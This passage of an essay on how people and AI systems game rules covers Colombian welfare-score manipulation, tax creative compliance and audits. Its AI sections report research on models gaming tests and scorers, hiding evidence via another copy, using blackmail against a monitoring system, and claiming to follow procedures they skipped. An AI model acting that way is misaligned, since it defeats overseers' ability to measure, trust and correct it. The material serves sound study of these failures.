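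Real rules use many pieces of information, which makes the best rule harder to find. For one broad class of costs, Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that comes close to it. For costs in general, they show that even an approximately best rule can be impractical to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to locally best rules, which no small change would improve. These limits concern the worst cases, so an agency may still find a decent rule. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard one even when they had misjudged the costs, though they modeled spammers' reactions instead of observing them.

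### When studying counts as gaming

In this model, Jury judges people by what they were before they responded to the rule. That makes sense for the unread books. But if an applicant responds to the pass mark by studying until she really is at 60, the model counts passing her as a mistake.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* when a rule can get people to make the kind of effort the evaluator wants. Their answer depends on what else people could do with the same effort. In a hypothetical course, an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's written exam and 2 to her oral exam. An hour of memorizing old papers adds 3 points to the written exam only, and an hour of rehearsing stock answers adds 3 to the oral only. If only the written exam counts, she will memorize. If both count equally, she will study, because studying earns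 her 4 points an hour while memorizing or rehearsing earns 3.

Now suppose each trick adds 5 points an hour. If she spends half an hour on each, she gains 2.5 points on each exam, which is more than an hour of study would add to either. She does better without studying no matter how the examiner weights the two exams, so the examiner needs a different exam. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that no decision rule can secure the desired effort in such a case, because people can always redirect that effort to something that raises their scores more.

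Some rules lead people to make real changes that the enforcer does not want. A benefits office, for example, wants applicants neither to hide their wages nor to give up work to qualify.

### Colombia's cutoff at 47

In the early 1990s Colombia began directing more of its social spending to the poor. Local officials interviewed families about their housing, utilities, education and household members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, from interviews between 1994 and 2003.

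At first many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held unusually large numbers of interviews before elections. Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and this gap grew over the following years.

A recession in 1999 made more Colombians poor, but that would not have bunched their scores just below 47. When Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, they found no jump there. They also checked that the formula does not itself produce more scores just below 47 than just above.

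Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with highly suspicious similarities in their answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31.

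By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of 7 percent of the health and social security budget. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in interviews from the six months before the vote. This suggests that politicians were using the program to win support.

Families did some of the cheating, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children. But the evidence points mainly to officials, who acted as enforcers toward families while being subject to the central government themselves. The government had committed itself to a formula, and officials responded to it much as Contestant would.

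Camacho and Conover ask whether this was necessarily bad. In some cases the formula may have missed poor people, and an official who lowered their scores was serving the formula's purpose, like the doctors who admitted veterans on paper to treat them. But a politician facing a close election also has reasons to help people that are unrelated to their poverty.

### Paying Kenyans to look rich

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps and judge applicants partly by how they use their phones. Borrowers have learned to change their habits to get bigger loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a similar app to test whether a rule could be designed in advance to account for such gaming. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and paid them rewards instead of lending them money.

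In some weeks the app paid participants to change one habit, for instance by giving them 3 shillings for every text they sent, which showed how easily people could change each habit. An extra cent per text led participants to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people.

The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone the app took for a high earner. Other participants earned rewards for seeming intelligent or for being active phone users. The app used either a standard rule or a robust rule, which gave less weight to habits people could easily change. High earners tended to send fewer texts, for example, so the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents per text. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because people can easily text less. Some participants saw the rule and could calculate what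 each change would earn them, while others knew only the goal.

| Typical error, all three goals | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule did about 8 percent worse than the hidden standard rule. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), puts the loss from disclosing the robust rule at 9.3 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

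So an agency may be able to publish its rule without giving up much accuracy. But there was little accuracy to lose in predicting income, since phone habits explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income between participants. Participants also had only a few dollars at stake and less than a week to respond to each offer. The researchers told them which tricks were effective, but a family at risk of losing its health insurance would probably try harder.

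The experiment also found that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability as for someone at the 10th. The two groups of applicants in the pass-mark example differ by the same ratio.

### Boilers, fine wine and orphan companies

The Colombian officials had to falsify records, but people with good lawyers can often defeat a rule while obeying every word of it. The legal scholar Doreen McBarnet calls this creative compliance. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia. Its examples show how creative compliance works, but not how much money governments lose by it.

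When the British government proposed a tax on heating fuel, some institutions, including university residences, found a way to avoid it. They would sell their boilers to a separate company but leave them in the basement. The company would buy the fuel, reclaim the tax as a business, and sell the institution hot water, which was not taxed.

When a rule is changed to stop people avoiding it, they may find another way around it. Financial firms in Britain avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying staff large bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognized exchange, firms paid bonuses in fine wine, which is easy to turn into cash but does not trade on such an exchange.

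The "orphan subsidiary" kept debts out of a company's accounts. British law required a parent company to report the debts of its subsidiaries, and defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could take half the equity and let its bank take the other half. The parent and the bank each appointed half the directors, but each of the parent's directors had two votes. The parent therefore controlled the board's decisions without meeting either part of the definition.

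Creative compliance gets cheaper after the first use, whereas each applicant in the pass-mark example pays for every false point. A scheme like the orphan subsidiary takes expensive lawyers to invent, but the next company can copy it for much less. The longer the rule stays the same, the more people can share the cost of the original idea.

### Software that looks for gaps

Computers may lower that cost further. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether large language models could check strategies for reducing American taxes, complete partial ones and invent new ones. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. This doesn't show that the strategy would survive in court, but experienced professionals struggle with tax advice too.

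Blair-Stanek and colleagues hope that tax agencies will use such models against abuse. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) likewise proposes translating legislation into a formal language that planning software can search, so that lawmakers can find loopholes before taxpayers do.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports a less impressive result, in which the language model GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the American tax code with only one of three prompting methods. The paper recommends using language models to help translate statutes into logical rules, and conventional software to apply those rules exactly and detect inconsistencies. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures are poor evidence about current models.

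Lawmakers and taxpayers can both use these tools, and it is hard to say who gains more. Lawmakers can search a draft for gaps before anyone relies on it, but they have to find every serious gap and agree on how to fix it, while a taxpayer needs to find only one. If the search becomes cheap, people who could never afford a tax lawyer might use gaps that only the rich use now. This would cost the government more, but it might also get the gaps closed sooner.

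### Keeping the rule secret

An obvious defense is to keep the rule secret. Colombia did this with its second census of the poor, which began in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Secrecy also seems to have helped in Kenya, where participants who knew only that they should act like high earners often changed their habits in the wrong direction, making fewer calls and sending more texts, although these changes were too erratic to be sure of.

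Hardt and colleagues note that information about a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often infer the rule by comparing who passes with who fails. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found that individuals manipulated the second Colombian census even though its formula was secret. Leaks probably reach well-connected people first.

Secrecy also harms people who have no wish to cheat. They cannot follow a rule they do not know, so a secret speed limit would not slow traffic. They also cannot easily challenge a mistake. Mia, the invented claimant whom income averaging left with a false debt of $5,200, could object to averaging only if she knew the department had used it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who do not fully understand the rule, or how their own actions affect what it measures. Such people may work hard at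 the wrong thing, even if they are trying to improve.

An agency can avoid some of this by publishing what the rule requires and keeping back only whom it will check.

### Random checks

In the pass-mark example, the office could leave the mark at 60 and investigate one successful applicant in ten. If it finds false points, it withdraws the pass and imposes a penalty of 80. Someone truly at 59 who buys one false point has a 90 percent chance of keeping a pass worth 10, so on average she can expect

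0.9 × 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 80 = 0.

She gains nothing by cheating, and anyone further below 60 would lose by it. Qualified applicants do not have to buy false points, as they would with a pass mark of 70. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats the risk of an audit as a lever that work on strategic classification has lacked, though a few earlier papers had modeled audits.

The drawback is that the penalty is eight times the value of the pass. If the office investigated one applicant in five, a penalty of 35 would be enough, but the office would need twice as many investigators. Large penalties are also dangerous when investigators make mistakes. Michigan's 400 percent penalty for fraud might have deterred cheats, but the agency also imposed it on tens of thousands of people whom it later cleared.

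Frequent checks can also teach people how to avoid them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2019 study of vendors in Chile who sold an endangered fish despite a ban. Stricter enforcement could help the vendors evade the ban by showing them how the inspectors worked. Inspecting at random times and places makes this harder.

An audit is little use against creative compliance, because the auditor finds nothing false. The company in the basement really does own the boilers.

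### Signals that are harder to fake

The robust rule in Kenya relied on things people could not easily change. Applicants' own statements are among the easiest things to change. According to research in Indonesia that Björkegren and colleagues cite, asking about flat-screen televisions in a census led people to report 16 percent fewer of them in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

The ideal signal requires a cheat to give up more than an honest person does. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to harmful software. The spammer could get past a filter by removing the link, but then the message would no longer serve his purpose. An honest sender loses nothing by leaving such links out.

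Few signals are this good. A benefits office might make applicants wait in line all morning to deter people who don't need the money, but the wait also keeps out a poor mother who cannot take a morning off work.

Signals that are hard to fake may also be less informative. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the standard rule had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody gamed it and about 3,961 when people did. The robust rule's error was 1.9 with gaming but 9.2 without it. An agency that overestimates how much people cheat would make worse decisions by switching to the robust rule. The loss of accuracy was much smaller in the Kenyan data. In weeks when nobody had a reason to game the rule, the robust rule's typical error was $3.75, compared with $3.70 for the standard rule.

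### Changing the rule

Companies often respond to gaming by retraining their models on recent data. In the same simulation, the first update cut the error from about 3,961 to 626, and the next two cut it to 8.4 and then 4.4. After a thousand updates, the error was almost as low as the robust rule's. When each update used only data from the round before, the rule never stopped switching between a high and a low weight on the habit that was easiest to change, because people stopped faking that habit whenever its weight was low, which made it look informative again.

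Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers in this simulation to illustrate the problem, so real agencies may do better or worse. They could do worse because a legislature that revises a rule once a year would need a thousand years to make a thousand updates, and each version would keep producing mistakes until the next one replaced it.

Revising a rule also hurts people who relied on the old one. A student who has spent two years preparing for an exam has a fair complaint if the examiners replace it a month beforehand, even if their aim is to catch cheats.

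### Judging by purpose

Many tax systems try to stop such gaming with a general anti-avoidance rule. This rule lets the authorities look past an arrangement's legal form when people have designed it to escape a tax, even if it satisfies every specific provision. Freedman, in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, argues for legislating a general principle of this kind, because company directors need more direction about their duties than appeals to morality can give. *Constructing Compliance* supports combining general principles about purpose with detailed rules throughout the tax code.

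This defense works in cases that audits miss. A court could determine the purpose of the boiler sale without much trouble. In the 1980s British judges began to look at the substance of tax schemes, and the Companies Act of 1989 replaced the narrow definition of a subsidiary with a broader one based on actual control.

McBarnet found that people could work around principles too. In one of the British tax cases, the judges remarked that a circular series of deals had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Advisers used this as a guide, making later schemes last longer and adding a business purpose, which they carefully recorded in the minutes. After the 1989 act, pairs of companies set up joint ventures in which each company owned half, and claimed that neither was in control.

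Honest taxpayers also want to know how the law applies to them, so they ask for guidance. When an agency explains how it will apply a principle in twenty situations, it has written twenty new rules. In *Spirit of the law*, Dodwell (2015) makes a related complaint about a British proposal that large businesses publish their tax strategies, including whether they try to follow the spirit of the law, which he calls a difficult concept.

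Enforcers are often reluctant to use such broad powers. From 1991 a British panel could challenge company accounts that followed the rules but failed to give "a true and fair view". By 2001 it had never used this principle against creative compliance. One reason is that even a successful case can backfire. In 1981 the government prosecuted directors who had included in their group's accounts a company that they had not fully acquired but said they already controlled. The government won and afterward stressed that companies must follow the exact definitions. Accountants later cited the case to defend the orphan subsidiary.

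Some uncertainty may be useful, because people who do not know how far a principle reaches may keep well away from its limits. David Tweedie, who led the British body that set accounting standards, compared its new regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower who might not win but would keep the crowd on edge. Critics object that broad powers invite arbitrary decisions and that people may learn what the law forbids only after they have acted. McBarnet takes these worries seriously but thinks creative compliance helped make the powers necessary. She concludes that changing the law will not be enough while people see it as material to work on. She wants taxpayers and their advisers to respect the policy behind the law, which is a reasonable hope, but an agency cannot order them to do so.

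### A founding rule cannot have it both ways

These choices are harder for a founding rule, because its founders wanted to bind the people who came after them. If nobody may change the rule, people can keep learning how to get around it. In the pass-mark example, suppose a false point cost 1 when the founders permanently set the mark at 70. If applicants later find a way to get false points for 0.5 each, everyone with a true score of 50 or more will pass. The office will still apply the founders' mark exactly, but it will pass the same people who would have passed at the old cost if it had ignored gaming and set the mark at 60.

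Officials can respond to gaming if they may raise the pass mark, change the test or judge applicants by the purpose of the license. But they then regain the power that the founders tried to take away, and an official who can reinterpret a rule to stop cheats can also reinterpret it to help his friends. Colombia faced a version of this choice. Local officials could exploit its known formula, while the secret one required citizens to trust the planners in the central government.

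Some founding rules largely escape the problem because people cannot easily fake what they measure. For more than two centuries, the U.S. Constitution has required senators to be at least thirty, and candidates cannot change their age to qualify. Founders could limit their permanent rules to facts of this kind, but few of the things that agencies care about, such as need or honesty, can be verified as reliably as age.

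Random checks interfere least with a founding rule because they leave its wording alone and a lottery can choose whom to investigate. Someone still has to set the penalties and decide what counts as cheating, and checks do not stop people who follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. To deal with them, founders could divide the power to respond, for example by letting a court apply the rule's purpose in a single case while only the legislature may rewrite the rule. This makes it harder for any one body to change the rule for its own benefit, but it also slows the response, which gives people more time to exploit a gap.

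## Whether trained AI systems follow the letter, the score or the purpose

Until recently, only people could apply a rule by its purpose. A rules engine would not recognize the sale of the boilers in the basement as a way to avoid tax, but a large language model often could. Whether the model then applies the rule by its purpose depends on how its developers trained it and what its operators instruct.

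A trained enforcer outside the school could fine the driver at three in the morning (excessive literalism) or send every patrol to the downhill stretch (pursuit of the score). It could also try to protect the children but misjudge how, and wave through the driver in the fog. Distinguishing these failures matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. Permission to depart from the rule's wording would help an overly literal system, but it would give a system that pursues a score more ways to raise it.

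### How training rewards a stand-in

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then usually ask human raters to pick the better of two answers it has written. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores. The raters' approval is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and the reward model's score is a proxy for the raters' approval.

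In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers heavily optimize a language model against a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of the raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers to score well on an imitation and graded the results with the original. The imitation's score kept rising, while the original's score rose for a time and then fell. Larger imitations, and those trained on more data, led to better scores from the original. Because the experiment used a model in place of human raters, it doesn't measure how far people's approval differs from the quality of the answers.

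Developers now also train models to do long tasks on a computer, such as repairing a program, and often reward them for passing automatic tests. Flattery is less likely to influence a test than a human rater. But a system with access to a computer may be able to engage in reward hacking by reading the test, interfering with it or writing a program that works only on the test's examples.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

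METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

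There was so much cheating that METR could not say how capable the model was:

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. When it excluded the attempts to cheat, for instance, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

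In pursuing a score, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used methods that its instructions prohibited, which shows that pursuing a score can violate both a rule's wording and its purpose. A speed camera may defeat a rule's purpose, but it always applies the rule as written.

METR notes that the wording of a task and its surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so its results do not give a rate for ordinary use. A confidentiality agreement also required OpenAI to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI confirms the basic finding in its system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks". In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.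 METR investigated and found in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, because that could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR said it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to evade monitoring. In one incident that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. An agency would face the same difficulty if its enforcer's detected cheating fell, because the number of detected cases is itself a proxy for how much cheating occurs.

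### Does cheating spread?

A system that cheats on programming tests might not misbehave in worse ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests rejected correct solutions, hinted at shortcuts such as ending the program before the tests ran, and rewarded it for passing. In the runs where the model discovered that cheating was rewarded, it cheated almost every time by the end of the run.

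Jose and Stastny then put the model in unrelated situations. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by fabricating evidence that a human colleague had broken securities rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitoring system. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse on these and other tests than models trained on a version of the problems without the shortcuts.

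How the researchers described the cheating greatly affected how much the model misbehaved elsewhere. In some runs, they told the model in the training prompt that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never learned to. It seems to have learned something different from cheating when cheating didn't break a rule.

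The researchers also tried to teach this lesson in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterward the model described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models that had not seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misconduct scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Asking an enforcer what a rule is for is therefore an unreliable check, because a model can give the desired answer and still learn the wrong thing from its next round of training.

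The study covers one model, with four or five training runs per condition, and another language model graded the misconduct. An earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also found that reward hacking led to wider misconduct and that a permissive prompt prevented this. But when Golechha and colleagues repeated the work on other models in 2026, they reported no measurable benefit from such prompts. The evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct is therefore stronger than the evidence that permissive prompts prevent it.

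### Agreeing to a procedure and skipping it

Enforcement often requires a set procedure as well as a result. An auditor may have to open every file, and a benefits officer may have to remove personal details before sharing a case. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether language models follow such instructions by comparing their reports with a log of their actions. Shin ran 2,031 sessions in thirteen experiments, mainly on six models from 2024 and 2025.

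The main finding is that none of the six models ever followed the procedure under default conditions, although they nearly always said they would. In this experiment, the models had 50 files to check and a tool that could process them in one batch. The default wording, however, appears in the paper simply as "check these files". When the prompt instead said "do NOT batch read", most of the models complied:

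| Model | Compliance with "check these files" | Compliance with "do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten sessions. The column of zeros probably reflects what models do when nobody insists on a method, more than broken promises. GPT-4o and Llama are the exceptions, and their results are harder to excuse. In a further experiment, models followed the procedure in all 30 sessions after a single correction.

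It is also unclear whether batch reading does any harm. If the purpose of opening files one at a time is to catch errors, a system that catches the same errors in one pass achieves that purpose. The results are more worrying for another task in the study, in which Shin told the models to find and mask personal information before analyzing a set of records. They did so in only 4 percent of sessions, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Masking the data after the analysis, or never, defeats the purpose of the instruction. When the required step was to write down a reason for each decision, the models complied 97 percent of the time.

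Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards what people can see in an answer. Raters can see written reasons but not the order in which a model handled the records. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's worker, who puts her effort into the task that earns a bonus. Shin's explanation fits the pattern, but it remains a guess because the study did not vary the models' original training.

Shin also proves that rewarding only text does not distinguish a system that follows the procedure from one that doesn't. Shin concludes that a gap between words and actions is inevitable under such training, but something else, such as an easier shortcut, would have to lead the system to skip the procedure. The proof also doesn't apply when developers reward a system for what it does on a computer, since they are no longer rewarding text alone.

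The practical lesson about auditing, that an agency using such a system should keep logs of its actions, is sounder. Nine people without special training read only the models' written answers, and most of them recognized none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed instructions. Language models judged the same texts somewhat better, but the logs of the model's actions almost always showed whether it had followed instructions.

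### Empty reasons in a simulated bank

A system can also follow a procedure without achieving anything. For example, a bank's policy may require its software to refer unclear transactions to a person and explain why. The explanation "The case requires further review due to the complexity of the situation" satisfies that policy but gives the reviewer no useful information.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, looked for such empty referrals in artificial banking cases. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a written policy and had it decide 300 cases under each of four conditions. They then repeated the test with mechanical rules around the model. Some of these rules decided clear cases without it, for instance by escalating any transaction over $1 million with a risk score above 0.7.

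Under ordinary conditions, 27 percent of referrals were empty with the written policy alone, and 7 percent with the mechanical rules. This difference was not statistically significant, because the model made few referrals on its own. When the researchers removed information from the cases, the rates were 45 and 9 percent, and the difference was significant.

The mechanical rules helped by taking cases away from the model, though, not by improving its explanations. The study gave every referral written by a rule a perfect score because the rule's template cites the exact threshold. About 41 percent of the referrals that the model still wrote itself were empty.

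The test for emptiness is itself a rather weak proxy. Referrals earn points for features such as a numeric value, a length of more than 30 words or the word "specifically". In the researchers' example, an empty referral scored 0.25 for specificity, just under the passing score of 0.3. Adding "specifically" would have added 0.10 and moved it into the informative group, without giving the reviewer any new information. Training a model on this measure would probably make it use the word often.

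The share of correct decisions also rose, from 42 percent to 91 percent under ordinary conditions. But the researchers had created the answer key with rules about risk, warning flags and missing information, much like the mechanical rules they were testing, so a high score was to be expected. When they removed information from the cases, accuracy with the mechanical rules fell to 39 percent, partly because the answer key still reflected the complete files. A system could therefore be marked wrong for sensibly referring an incomplete case to a person.

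The model with the written policy judged cases inconsistently. In a third of cases, it changed its decision after the researchers reordered the information and softened the language about risk, while leaving the numbers the same. Neither literalism nor pursuit of a score explains this, because the policy had not changed and no score was at stake.

### When the words and the purpose disagree

None of these tests directly measures what a model does when obeying a rule would defeat the rule's purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) came closer in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. They gave 115 people and several language models short stories about rules. One rule, similar to Schauer's example, banned dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. In one story, a man brings in a well-behaved service dog, which violates the rule's wording but not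 its purpose. In another, a woman brings in a squawking parrot, which the wording allows even though it disturbs customers. The people and models rated how strongly they agreed that the character had broken the rule.

Wording and purpose both affected the answers given by people and by every model. Some of the stories were written after the first four models' training data ended, so those models could not have memorized the answers. People relied slightly less on the wording in these new stories, which the researchers had not expected, and the models shifted in the same direction. In a later round, newer models' average answers to the stories typically had a correlation of about 0.91 with people's.

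The models still differed. When the models were told to reflect before answering, Claude 3 Opus said the rule was broken in 98 percent of cases that violated only its wording and 24 percent of those that violated only its purpose. For Gemini Pro 1.5, the figures were 70 and 49 percent. An agency that switched from one model to the other could unintentionally change how strictly it enforces a rule.

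Thinking for longer does not reliably make people or AI models apply rules less literally. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on a rule's wording than those who had to answer within four seconds. When Nunes and colleagues let five models from 2025 and 2026 reason for longer, most gave much the same answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the wording fell by about an eighth between the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

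Language models look much more rigid in experiments with legal cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 U.S. federal judges. Their versions of the case varied in whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas sympathy had some influence on the judges. In another experiment, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules correctly every time.

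Eric Posner thinks this consistency may be a weakness, because law students are also rigid and few people would want them as judges. His article with Saran argues that human judges can depart from rules when following them would lead to bad moral, social or policy outcomes. Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes this argument. But sympathy is a poor test of whether someone understands a law's purpose, since a law against war crimes presumably isn't meant to spare likable defendants. A judge swayed by a likable defendant may be showing mercy, or may be playing favorites as the Boston housing employees did.

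*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examined a broader conflict between law and justice. It compared three models with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions largely disregarded justice when the instruction was to follow the law, and disregarded the law when the instruction was to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Models asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own were somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

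These findings suggest that literalism depends heavily on instructions. The same model can be extremely literal or hardly literal at all, and the difficulty is getting it to weigh both a rule's wording and its purpose in one case. The findings also fit the stories about dogs and parrots. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, while Katz and Zamir asked for a decision. A model can recognize that a service dog won't cause the problem a sign is meant to prevent and still turn the dog away because its operator told it to enforce the sign.

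Models also vary less in their answers than people do. This is good for equal treatment, but it means one mistaken reading can affect every case, as with the Dutch student grant software.

### Rules or judgment?

Developers disagree about how much to rely on explicit rules. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, of the bank Santander, want to take decisions away from the model wherever plain data can settle them. They argue that if the same model interprets a policy and decides whether it has complied, the policy is only a recommendation. A fixed threshold is predictable, and an auditor can check whether the system applied it.

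Anthropic gives more weight to judgment in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its model Claude to think and behave. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make it harder for users to talk a model into bad conduct. But rules cannot anticipate every situation, and Anthropic fears that a narrow rule may also affect how Claude sees itself. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where this did the person no good, it might generalize that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, which would make it resemble the insecure officials Blau described.

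The experiments on reward hacking make this worry more plausible because they show that what a model learns from programming tests can affect its conduct elsewhere, though they don't show that a harmless but clumsy rule would have such an effect. Testing that would require training one model on the rule and another on the reasons for it, then comparing the two on unrelated tasks.

Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for Claude, including one against helping anyone who seeks weapons capable of mass casualties. In such cases, wrongly making an exception would do far more harm than wrongly refusing. The law professor Michael Dorf points out in Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* that the U.S. Constitution also mixes strict rules with more general ones. It sets a minimum age of 25 for members of the House, but uses much broader language for most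 of the rights people argue about.

Dorf was struck by Anthropic's statement that models need "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" if they are to show good judgment in new situations. If one replaces "models" with "Justices of the Supreme Court", he suggests, the sentence becomes an argument against originalism, at least where originalists try to turn the Constitution's broad phrases into fixed rules based on history. (Originalists hold that judges should give the text the meaning it had when it was adopted.)

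He put this comparison to Claude, whose replies make up much of the article. Claude answered that people often defend originalism as a way to keep unelected judges from imposing their own values. It added that citizens can, at least in theory, amend the U.S. Constitution, while Anthropic can revise Claude's without any democratic process. Dorf agreed in principle but objected that history often fails to settle the disputed cases, so judges who claim to follow it may be hiding their own values. He also found Claude's answers a bit sycophantic and said it had misunderstood one of his points. This is a small example of the errors that anyone relying on a model's interpretation has to expect.

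Dorf's objection also applies to detailed rules for AI, since a rule that looks precise may leave the hard cases to whoever interprets it. Developers increasingly use language models to check whether other models have followed the rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested such checkers with a set of 57 rules. They tended to find a rule violated less often when the prompt included all the rules than when it included only that one. The single-rule verdicts were not necessarily more accurate, because one rule can qualify another. But if a verdict depends on how many other rules are in the prompt, compliance with a long rulebook is harder to check than it looks.

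Broad principles are harder to check than fixed rules. An auditor can establish that a car was travelling at 30, but can only argue about whether fining its driver protected children. Judgment is therefore more reasonable where someone reviews a sample of decisions and the people affected can appeal. Fixed rules are safer where nobody will review the decisions, provided someone keeps the rules up to date.

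### Finding the cause of a bad decision

An official who is working to improve a count will keep doing so after a rule is rewritten, and an agency can test a machine for the same behavior by changing a rule and running the same cases again. If the agency exempts empty streets at night from the speed limit, a system that follows the letter of the rule will stop fining the driver at three in the morning. A system that pursues tickets will keep looking for the street that yields the most of them until its developers change the reward and retrain it. A system that follows the rule's purpose but misjudges the fog may improve once somebody explains how far a driver can see in it.

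Such trials are less reliable when the system can detect that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in, so an agency would also have to compare the trial results with logs of the system's ordinary work.

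## The argument that automated enforcement of founding goals worsens displacement

Founders who want to bind their successors have so far had to rely on people, who die, forget and pursue their own careers. Some researchers think advanced AI could preserve a founding goal intact. A skeptic would expect AI to stray from the goal's purpose faster than people do, while still following its wording.

### Storing a purpose in a mind

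In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the fullest case for the optimistic view. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years.

The argument starts from the premise that writing stores too little. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they didn't record enough of their views. A charter likewise records too little of what its founders thought.

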